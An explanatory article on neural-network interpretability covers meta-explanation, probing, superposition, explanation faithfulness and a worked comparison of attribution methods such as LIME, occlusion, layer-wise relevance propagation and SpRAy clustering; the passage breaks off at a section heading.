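# Meta-explanation of neural networks: probing learned representations and translating them into human-friendly concepts

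## What a learned representation is and why heatmaps do not explain it

Meta-explanation methods describe what a neural network has learned in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers (the "weights") by adjusting them until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Researchers then have to work out what the network learned from those examples.

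Many explanation methods deal with single predictions. When a network labels a photograph "horse", such a method typically produces a heatmap, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the label. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued that heatmaps leave too much of the explaining to the viewer, and used the term "meta-explanation" for two kinds of method that might do more. One groups many single explanations to find a network's general strategies, and the other interprets the network's internal numbers in terms of concepts people know.

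### From input to activations

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition and is now often studied in interpretability research. It gives a photograph a score for each of 1,000 labels, such as "sandbar" or "fireboat". The network computes these scores through a stack of layers with hundreds of neurons each. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results into one total, and replaces that total with zero if it is negative. These outputs are the network's activations.

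InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every patch of the image, so each neuron produces hundreds of values for one photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents these values as a three-dimensional block whose width and height are positions in the image and whose depth is the list of neurons (or "channels"). The numbers at any one position, perhaps 512 of them with one per neuron, describe that patch.

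These lists respond to different things in different layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million images through InceptionV1, averaged similar activations together, and generated an image that would produce each average. In an early layer, the generated images were textures and simple patterns. In the middle layers they were things like eyes, leaves and water, which many labels share, and by the last layers they were close to the labels themselves. For instance, a middle layer had separate activations for sand and water, both of which counted towards "sandbar", while a later layer had one activation for the two together. The evidence for "fireboat" in a middle layer came from windows, cranes and water. The network needed the combination to get the label right, because windows alone counted more strongly towards "streetcar".

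A language model works in a similar way, but on text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list of numbers for each token's position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how such a list changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Every later layer reads the list and writes something back to it. After the last layer, multiplying the list by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers have found simple information in these lists, such as the part of speech of the current word or the length of a line in characters, as well as representations of the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation,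 and the awareness of being in a test.

The terms used here for a layer's activations largely follow the glossary in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A *unit* is a single neuron or channel, one entry in the list of activations. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. If a layer's activations are *h* = (*h*₁, …, *hₙ*) and a direction is *v* = (*v*₁, …, *vₙ*), the strength of that direction for the input is *h*₁*v*₁ + … + *hₙvₙ*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of three units gives (2, 0.5, 3) for a photograph of a zebra, and that stripes correspond to the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The strength of "striped" is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1.6.

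A layer's *representation* is how its activations encode information about inputs, meaning which differences between inputs change the activations and in which directions.

### Concepts, and units that respond to several

Here, a concept is a property that people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "written in French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, uses a broader definition: a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a human name. The narrower definition suits meta-explanation because an explanation in terms nobody can name is little help to a reader. But it means that a network may encode things that no list of concepts will cover.

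Some units, though not all, come close to standing for a single concept. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and another that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. They gave seven arguments that the curve neurons really detect curves. In one, they set the weights by hand according to their theory and checked that the result behaved like the original.

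However, training scores only a network's outputs, so its internal representations need not be this tidy. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate items, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called *polysemantic*.

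Olah and colleagues traced how such a mixture forms between two layers of the network. One middle layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, which responds to wheels at the bottom of a patch and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the information about cars over several neurons, most of which mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and explain it as a way to save neurons. Later layers can still recover whether a dog or a car was present, as long as the two do not appear together. A layer can represent many more concepts than it has neurons this way, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition also makes the network harder to interpret, because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands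 for 25 possible connections.

How much this matters in practice is still disputed. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports earlier work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than any one unit did, which supports studying directions. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) recently reported that the neurons in one type of language-model layer describe its computation as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sparse means that few pieces are active at a time, which is not quite the same as each piece having one meaning. Still, the result suggests that researchers may have given up on single neurons a little early.

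### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap scores only the pixels, so it leaves out all of this structure between the pixels and the label. Some methods compute the scores by covering up parts of the image (occlusion), others by fitting a simple model around the input (LIME) or passing the output score backwards through the layers (layer-wise relevance propagation). All of these methods reduce the combined effect of every layer to one number per pixel. Barez and colleagues write that such maps can highlight influential regions without revealing how the model represents those pixels in its activations.

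A heatmap marks certain pixels as important but does not connect them to the objects or the scene in the picture, so a person has to decide what the bright area stands for. Samek and Müller called this limitation the "low abstraction level" of explanations and warned that interpreting the heatmap "can be difficult and erroneous".

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not what the network detects there. For example, some networks tell wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture. A heatmap for such a network would be bright over the ground around the animal, which could mean that the network detects snow, whiteness or the absence of grass. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how it would classify a wolf on a pale beach, and the heatmap is consistent with all of them.

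Heatmaps are still useful for finding some mistakes. The winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Organisers and participants had missed the watermark for years, and Samek and Müller point out that an explanation of a single test image can be enough to expose this sort of mistake. A watermark is easy to identify from a heatmap because it is a small, separate object with its own place in the picture. A texture or a colour is harder to identify because it covers the same pixels as the object that carries it.

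Heatmaps also show only what Samek and Müller call "first-order" information, meaning which pixels were relevant but not whether they matter on their own or only in combination. In the fireboat example, the windows, the crane and the water might all light up, but the heatmap would not show that windows without water would have pointed to a streetcar. Each heatmap also covers only one input, so a person who wants to understand the network in general has to look at thousands. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that summarising and interpreting relevance scores across many inputs is itself hard.

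### The two kinds of meta-explanation

The first remedy Samek and Müller described is to aggregate heatmaps. SpRAy, for example, clusters the heatmaps for a whole dataset, and each cluster represents one strategy the network follows. The second is to interpret the representations directly. Network Dissection measures which labelled concepts a single unit responds to, and other work tests how much a concept the user chooses matters to a prediction.

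Clustering reduces the number of guesses, since a person inspects a handful of groups instead of thousands of heatmaps, but someone still has to look at each group and say what its members have in common. Interpreting representations builds the concept into the method, so the result is already named. However, someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, and a method that compares units with a fixed list of labels cannot return one that is missing from the list.

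Samek and Müller suggest that a patient might want an explanation of what affected their own result, while a hospital or drug regulator would care more about the patterns the system has learned from many patients.

The term "meta-explanation" has been used loosely from the start. Samek and Müller's list of explanation types applies it only to the clustering of heatmaps and puts the study of learned representations under a different type. A few pages later, their overview of methods groups the two under one name. Most later authors have used other terms. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote of "concept-based" explanation the same year, *Cause and Effect* (2021) also used that term, and Lee and colleagues shortened it to "concept explanation". Others speak of global explanation, meaning any account that covers a model's behaviour over many inputs. Barez and colleagues divide the field into concept-based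 approaches, probing and mechanistic interpretability, and they use the last term only for work that both examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to test cause and effect.

The practice is much older than any of these names. According to Barez and colleagues' history, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks learn representations spread over many units. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image network respond to in 2014. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict properties such as sentence length from a network's activations. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns an activation into a passage of ordinary text.

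### Presence, use and faithfulness

A concept is *present* in a representation if it can be read from the activations, but this does not show that the network *uses* the concept, meaning that it relies on it. Suppose that in the three-unit layer from the zebra illustration, the third unit tracks daylight, and the next layer ignores it, computing the score for "zebra" as *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. A probe trained on the three-unit layer would easily detect daylight. But setting the third unit to zero would not change the zebra score, so daylight is present but not used for that score.

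In real networks, few weights are exactly zero and directions overlap, but the problem is the same. Lee and colleagues trace it to researchers training the probe separately from the network, so the probe may pick up only a correlation between the activations and the concept. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier worry that complex probes are especially prone to infer features the network does not use.

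A natural way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and called it "amnesic probing". As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, they found that a probe's success need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) provides a more recent example. It studied whether language models encode which broader category a thing belongs to. Accuracy at recovering the category from the activations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. The researchers also scored how far the directions they found controlled the models' word predictions. That score was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, but in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B it was often low even where accuracy was reasonable.

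An explanation of a network may also be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

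They also explain why asking people cannot measure faithfulness. A system could highlight random but meaningful words whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

Meta-explanation is meant to reduce the guesswork of reading heatmaps by putting a representation into familiar words, but people also believe familiar words more easily than heatmaps. Anthropic warns that its generated explanations can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details, and its researchers read them for general themes rather than individual claims. There is also no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is faithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing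 tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so all of them would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. It makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs. Faithfulness also depends on exactly what the explanation claims. The three-unit layer does encode daylight, but it would be false to say that daylight helps it recognise zebras, even though a reader could easily find that claim more convincing.

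## Telling the four families of explanation apart

What an explanation means about a network depends on the procedure that produced it, and similar pictures from different procedures can mean rather different things. Samek and Müller sort these procedures into four families. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Local perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. Propagation methods pass the output score back through the layers. Meta-explanation looks for patterns across many inputs. The first three usually produce a heatmap, so they are easy to confuse.

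A single unit with two inputs shows how the methods differ. Suppose the unit computes *f* = max(0, 2*a* + *b* − 1), where the numbers are invented for illustration. The −1 is a bias, a constant that a network learns along with its weights and adds to the weighted sum. Here it sets a threshold, so the output stays at zero until 2*a* + *b* exceeds 1. At *a* = *b* = 1 the output is 2, and the methods credit different amounts of it to *a* and *b*.

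### Surrogates: a simple model that fits nearby

A surrogate answers the question "which simple rule behaves like the network close to this input?" The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
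2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the network on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, using at most *K* patches and minimising the weighted squared error.

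The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For text, the procedure removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

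LIME needs only a model's outputs, not access to its internals, but it has to run the model thousands of times for each explanation. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. Hardware has improved since then.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. First, patches may be unable to express what the network responds to. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no list of visible and hidden patches will explain why. Second, the network's behaviour may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear model fits. In that case the user can at least measure how poorly the linear model fits the samples.

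A third problem is that the linear fit depends on the choice of "nearby" samples. If all the samples lie very close to *a* = *b* = 1, the two-input unit stays above its threshold and the best linear fit has slopes of exactly 2 and 1. But LIME switches inputs off altogether. The four on-off combinations give outputs of 2 (both on), 1 (only *a*), 0 (only *b*) and 0 (neither), and the best linear fit that weights them equally has slopes of 1.5 and 0.5.

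### Local perturbation: change the input and see

The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes under an infinitesimal perturbation of each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw heatmaps for image classifiers. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but requires access to the network's derivatives, which online services rarely provide. For the two-input unit, the gradient is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, matching the slopes of the close-up fit.

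Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that a car detector's gradient shows what makes an image "more/less a car", not what makes it a car. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) make a similar objection in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. For a purely linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so every image gets the same heatmap. The two-input unit's gradient is also constant above its threshold. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, the output is only 0.3, but the gradient is still 2 and 1.

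Gradients have two further problems in deep networks. The first is saturation, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains: an input may matter a great deal overall but have almost no effect on the score when it changes slightly. The second is that gradients can change abruptly between similar inputs. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the prediction, so a heatmap based on it would flicker from frame to frame for no visible reason.

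Integrated gradients remedies saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. It then multiplies the average by the change in each input. For the two-input unit and a reference of (0, 0), the gradient is zero for the first third of the path and (2, 1) for the rest, which gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3. However, Samek and colleagues found that the method can pick out the pixels to which a network is most sensitive without finding the whole pattern. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels from a picture of a dog, the network lost most of its confidence, but the picture looked almost intact to a person.

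Occlusion is cruder and easier to understand. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In the two-input unit, setting *a* to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting *b* to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. The two drops add up to 3, which is more than the unit's original output of 2.

Occlusion works on any model that returns a score, including one accessible only through a web page. It is slow, because each patch needs its own run, and halving the spacing between patches roughly quadruples the number of runs. The network may also be reacting to the grey square itself, since grey squares are unusual in photographs. Removing inputs one at a time also misses inputs that can substitute for each other. For example, max(*a*, *b*) at *a* = *b* = 1 stays at 1 when either input is removed,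 so occlusion scores both at zero.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with the last problem by averaging an input's effect over every possible set of other inputs. The number of sets doubles with each new input. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at 15 or 20 inputs, so images require approximations.

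Fong and Vedaldi's own method, meaningful perturbation, searches for a mask *m* over the image that minimises λ × (amount deleted) + (score of the class after deletion). It therefore favours small deletions that greatly lower the class score. For the two-input unit, it deletes *a* and keeps *b*. The search takes about 300 steps per image. Samek and Müller call the method model-agnostic, but the search follows the network's gradient at each step, so in practice it needs more access to the network than occlusion does.

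In one picture, a spoon mattered more to the label "chocolate sauce" than the jar of sauce, according to the method. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring each in turn, and blurring the spoon had the larger effect. They suspect that the training images for "chocolate sauce" contain more spoons than jars. The search can also exploit quirks of the network. Some early masks had swirls along the rim of a cup, which changed the network's output without removing the object. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks less common by forcing the mask to be smooth and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

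### Propagation: share out the score, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output score among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP first gives the output neuron a "relevance" equal to its score. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

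There are several rules for the division. The simplest to follow counts only positive contributions. Let *z*ⱼₖ be the activation of neuron *j* times its weight into neuron *k*, or zero if the weight is negative. Neuron *j* then receives

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*z*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ,

where the sum over *i* covers all the neurons feeding *k*. The fractions for each *k* add up to 1, so relevance is neither lost nor created on the way down. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls a heatmap "conservative" if its pixel scores sum to the network's output.

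In the two-input unit, *a* contributes 2 and *b* contributes 1 to the positive total of 3. So *a* receives 2/3 of the output of 2, which is 4/3, and *b* receives 1/3 of it, which is 2/3. The rule has a justification for units like this one, where the inputs are never negative and the bias is zero or negative. But the two shares add up to the output because the rule ignores the bias. A version of LRP that includes the bias and all the weights in the total would give 2 to *a*, 1 to *b* and −1 to the bias, which isn't part of the image. The inputs' shares would then sum to 3 again.

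LRP needs the most access of the three. It requires the weights and activations of every layer, and the layers must be ones its rules can handle. But it is fast. In Samek and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, an image network, it produced 204 explanations a second, against 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. LRP is also now used on networks it wasn't originally designed for. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) mentions recent uses on the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and on Mamba, an alternative to it.

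The more serious worry is that the heatmaps may hardly depend on what the network learned. The positive rule multiplies together matrices of non-negative numbers, one per layer. With many layers, the product tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which turns any starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) showed that this happens to the positive rule and to many related methods. The heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph would then look nearly alike. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why such heatmaps are readable and agree with occlusion, yet barely change when the network's parameters are replaced with random numbers.

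Montavon and colleagues recommended the positive rule as a default in 2017, so this problem affects standard practice. Using all the weights avoids the collapse, but it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, and Letzgus and colleagues describe the results as typically noisy. The later reviews favour LRP-γ, in which the number γ sets how strongly positive weights count. At γ = 0 it is the noisy version, and as γ grows it approaches the positive rule. The user therefore has to choose γ to balance noise against insensitivity, and different layers may need different values.

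### Why the scores disagree

Here are the results for the two-input unit at *a* = *b* = 1, where the output is 2:

| Method | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or a linear fit to very close samples | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion (set each input to zero) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal-weight linear fit to the four on-off combinations | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley values, with zero for a missing input | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
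| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| LRP, positive-contribution rule | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The scores differ only because the methods treat the −1 differently, and none of them is a miscalculation. The gradient and occlusion leave it out of the inputs' scores. Shapley values assign half of it to each input, and LRP assigns two thirds to *a* and one third to *b*. If the unit were 2*a* + *b*, every method in the table would give 2 and 1. Samek and colleagues prove more generally that occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the simplest form of LRP give the same scores for linear models without a bias.

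A real network has thousands of thresholds, so the choices matter much more. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which changes count as nearby, and what quantity the layers must conserve. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method of this kind can satisfy every property in a small, reasonable set. So better engineering won't make the methods converge, and a heatmap means little unless its caption states these choices.

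### Meta-explanation: what the unit responds to in general

Someone who knows all the scores in the table, and even the exact formula, still cannot tell what the two-input unit is for. It could detect stripes or fences. The formula describes how the unit combines *a* and *b*, and the scores show how the result splits between them at one point, but neither connects the unit to anything in the world.

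To find out, someone has to run many labelled inputs through the network and compare the labels with the unit's output. Suppose *a* and *b* are activations from an earlier layer, and the dataset has 1,000 photographs, 200 of them labelled "striped". The unit's output exceeds 1 for 180 photographs, and 150 of those are striped. The unit responds strongly to three quarters of the striped photographs, and five sixths of its strong responses are to stripes, so "striped" is a fair description of it. Reaching that description requires the labels and the unit's output on the other 999 photographs, which no single input contains.

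The fourth family explains the model or its representation across a dataset. Grouping heatmaps, as SpRAy does, requires the same access to the model as the heatmap method, while interpreting a unit or a layer requires its activations. Both can take a lot of computation. At the 2020 speeds, LRP would take about 80 minutes to produce heatmaps for a million images and occlusion would take almost five days, which is why Samek and colleagues recommend LRP for studies of whole datasets. Labelling the images may cost more than the computation for either approach.

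The answers also depend on the dataset. If every photograph of stripes in the example shows a zebra on grass, the counts fit "grass" just as well as "striped". Telling the two apart requires photographs with only one of them, such as striped shirts or empty lawns. As with a probe, the counts can show that a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

### Methods that cross the borders

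Some methods fit more than one of the four families. Samek and Müller give SmoothGrad as an example. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results. Samek and Müller describe it alongside LIME because both sample the neighbourhood of an input, but add that it also counts as a gradient method. The gradient family seems the better place for it, because SmoothGrad doesn't fit a surrogate model as LIME does, and Smilkov and colleagues present it as an add-on that can smooth any gradient-based heatmap. The 2020 review also classifies it as a gradient method.

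The averaging matters most near a threshold. At *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the two-input unit is on its threshold, where the gradient is (0, 0) on one side and (2, 1) on the other. Half of the noisy copies fall on each side, so SmoothGrad averages the two gradients to (1, 0.5). Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest heatmaps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. But the noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that this leaves noise in almost every SmoothGrad heatmap, with a share as high as 12.6%.

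Kernel SHAP, a popular way to approximate Shapley values, also mixes families. It covers up random sets of inputs, as occlusion does, and then fits a linear surrogate to the results, as LIME does.

Activation maximisation is harder to classify because it resembles both methods that explain a prediction and methods that explain a model. It searches for an input that makes a chosen unit or class score as high as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the input small. For the two-input unit with a penalty of *a*² + *b*², the result is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Samek and Müller list it among perturbation methods and compare it with meaningful perturbation, which looks for the smallest change to a photograph that makes the score low. Activation maximisation looks for the smallest change to a grey image that makes the score high. The mathematics is much the same, but activation maximisation produces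 a prototype of what the network has learned instead of explaining a particular photograph. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Samek and Müller group it with the methods for explaining representations.

Montavon and colleagues show that there is no sharp line between explaining a class and explaining a single image. They add a second penalty that holds the search close to a particular photograph. As the penalty grows, the prototype turns into that photograph and is no longer informative, so the useful question is no longer "what does this class look like?" but "what in this picture makes it typical of the class?" They also warn that pushing the search too hard towards realistic images gives better-looking results but may hide the mistakes a person was looking for. Samek and Müller cite a network with 1,000 categories that had never learned dumbbells separately from the arm that lifts them. Forcing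 its prototype to look like a realistic photograph of a dumbbell could hide this mistake.

Fong and Vedaldi's term for explanations, "meta-predictors", can also be confused with meta-explanation. They mean that an explanation is a rule for predicting a model's output, so its accuracy can be measured. Some of their rules are general, such as "rotating an image does not change the answer". But the method they built edits one image at a time, so it belongs in the perturbation family.

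They also compared their masks at the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes, and found that the eyes mattered more in every class. This combines explanations of single predictions into a claim about how the network generally behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME similarly selects a small, varied set of LIME explanations to represent the whole model. Explanations from any of the first three families can be used to build explanations in the fourth.

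Propagation can also be used to probe learned representations. Montavon and colleagues note that LRP can restrict its heatmap to the relevance that flows through one chosen neuron, and concept relevance propagation later developed this idea.

### Other ways to divide the field

These cases suggest that the taxonomy separates the first three families by how they compute an answer, but the fourth by what the answer is about. The same research group has since revised the taxonomy. The 2020 review, which Samek and Müller wrote with three colleagues, lists four families: surrogates, occlusion, gradients and LRP. Meta-explanation is no longer a family, and the review places SpRAy among the extensions of explanation and methods that use concept directions, such as concept activation vectors, under "other methods". A year later, Letzgus and colleagues used three families (removal, gradients and propagation)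 and moved surrogates to "other" as well.

The two later reviews concentrate on scores for individual inputs, which partly explains the change. Still, their arrangement is more consistent because all its families serve the same purpose. However, it splits up meta-explanation, the part that deals with what a network has learned.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which draws on more than 50 surveys, treats these as separate traits. One is whether an explanation is local (about a single prediction) or global (about the model as a whole). Another is whether the method needs access to the model's internals. LIME and LRP are both local, but only LRP needs that access. This scheme is clearer than four families, although some methods are still hard to classify. Samek and Müller treat concept activation vectors as a tool for understanding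 the model, while the 2020 review describes them as a way of explaining individual predictions.

More recent schemes tend to merge the first three families into one, so LIME and LRP, which Samek and Müller put in separate families, end up in the same branch. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) sorts explanations into four families: scores for inputs, concept-based explanations, altered images that would have changed the answer, and justifications in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues also put all the scoring of inputs under one heading. Sarpong and Commey treat concept methods as a separate programme that complements their own.

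Sorting methods by question or by stage gives different groups again. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) sorts them by the question they answer, and puts LIME under "How?" with decision trees and other models that people can read directly. This hides an important difference, since LIME's line only approximates a model, whereas a decision tree is the model itself.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by stage instead: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the way the results reach people. This scheme is too coarse to distinguish LIME, occlusion and LRP, which all fall under the model's output. It is still a useful reminder that even a perfect heatmap doesn't show how the data were collected.

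### Choosing by the question

For a person with a model and a question, the name of the family matters less than what the method can answer and what it needs:

| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this input does the answer depend on? | Occlusion, or LIME for a short list of patches or words | Only the model's outputs, and time for many runs |
| Which small changes would raise or lower the score? | Gradient, preferably smoothed | Derivatives |
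| What is the least I could remove to change the answer? | Meaningful perturbation | Derivatives, and a few hundred steps per image |
| How does this score divide among the inputs? | LRP or integrated gradients | All layers for LRP; derivatives and a reference input for integrated gradients |
| What would an ideal example of this class look like to the network? | Activation maximisation | Derivatives, and a decision about how realistic the image must be |
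| Which strategies does the model use across a dataset? | Grouped heatmaps | A dataset, and a fast heatmap method |
| What does this unit or layer encode? | Comparison of activations with concepts | Activations, and usually labelled examples |

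## Grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies

Grouping heatmaps shows which strategies a model uses across a dataset, including ones nobody intended. Researchers often call the unintended ones *Clever Hans strategies*, after a horse that became famous around 1900 because he seemed able to count, when he was actually watching his trainer's reactions. A model with a Clever Hans strategy gets right answers from an accidental cue in the data, such as the watermark on the horse photographs.

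A test score doesn't reveal such a strategy if the test images contain the same cue, and a single heatmap can reveal it only if someone looks at an image that has the cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to let a person check a whole dataset without looking at every heatmap.

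### How SpRAy works

SpRAy examines one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but other heatmap methods would also work.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one size. They added up the relevance in each square of a 20 × 20 grid, and got much the same groups with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most like it. They set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about six for 500 images.
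4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group.
6. Have a person look at each group and work out what its members share.

The Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*. The matrix *W* has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's number of links. If *v* is a list with one value per heatmap, then entry *i* of *Lv* is the sum of *vᵢ* − *vⱼ* over all heatmaps *j* linked to heatmap *i*. A number λ is an eigenvalue of *L* if *Lv* = λ*v* for some *v* that is not all zeros.

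Suppose there are six heatmaps, three bright in the centre and three bright in the bottom left corner. Linking each one to the two most like it produces two separate triangles. If *v* is constant within each triangle, all the differences are zero, so *Lv* = 0. There are two independent lists of this kind, one for each triangle, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice.

In the other four independent lists, the values add up to zero within each triangle. The values of heatmap *i*'s two neighbours therefore add up to −*vᵢ*, so the sum of differences is 2*vᵢ* + *vᵢ* = 3*vᵢ*. This gives the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue shows that there are two groups.

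Real heatmaps rarely separate this cleanly. If one extra link joins the two triangles, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump still comes after the second. The list *v* for 0.44 is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so the clustering algorithm can use it to tell them apart. With many more links between the triangles, the jump would disappear and the eigenvalues would no longer be evidence for two groups.

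Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images. Its eigenvalues for the two separate triangles would be 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

### Horses and source tags

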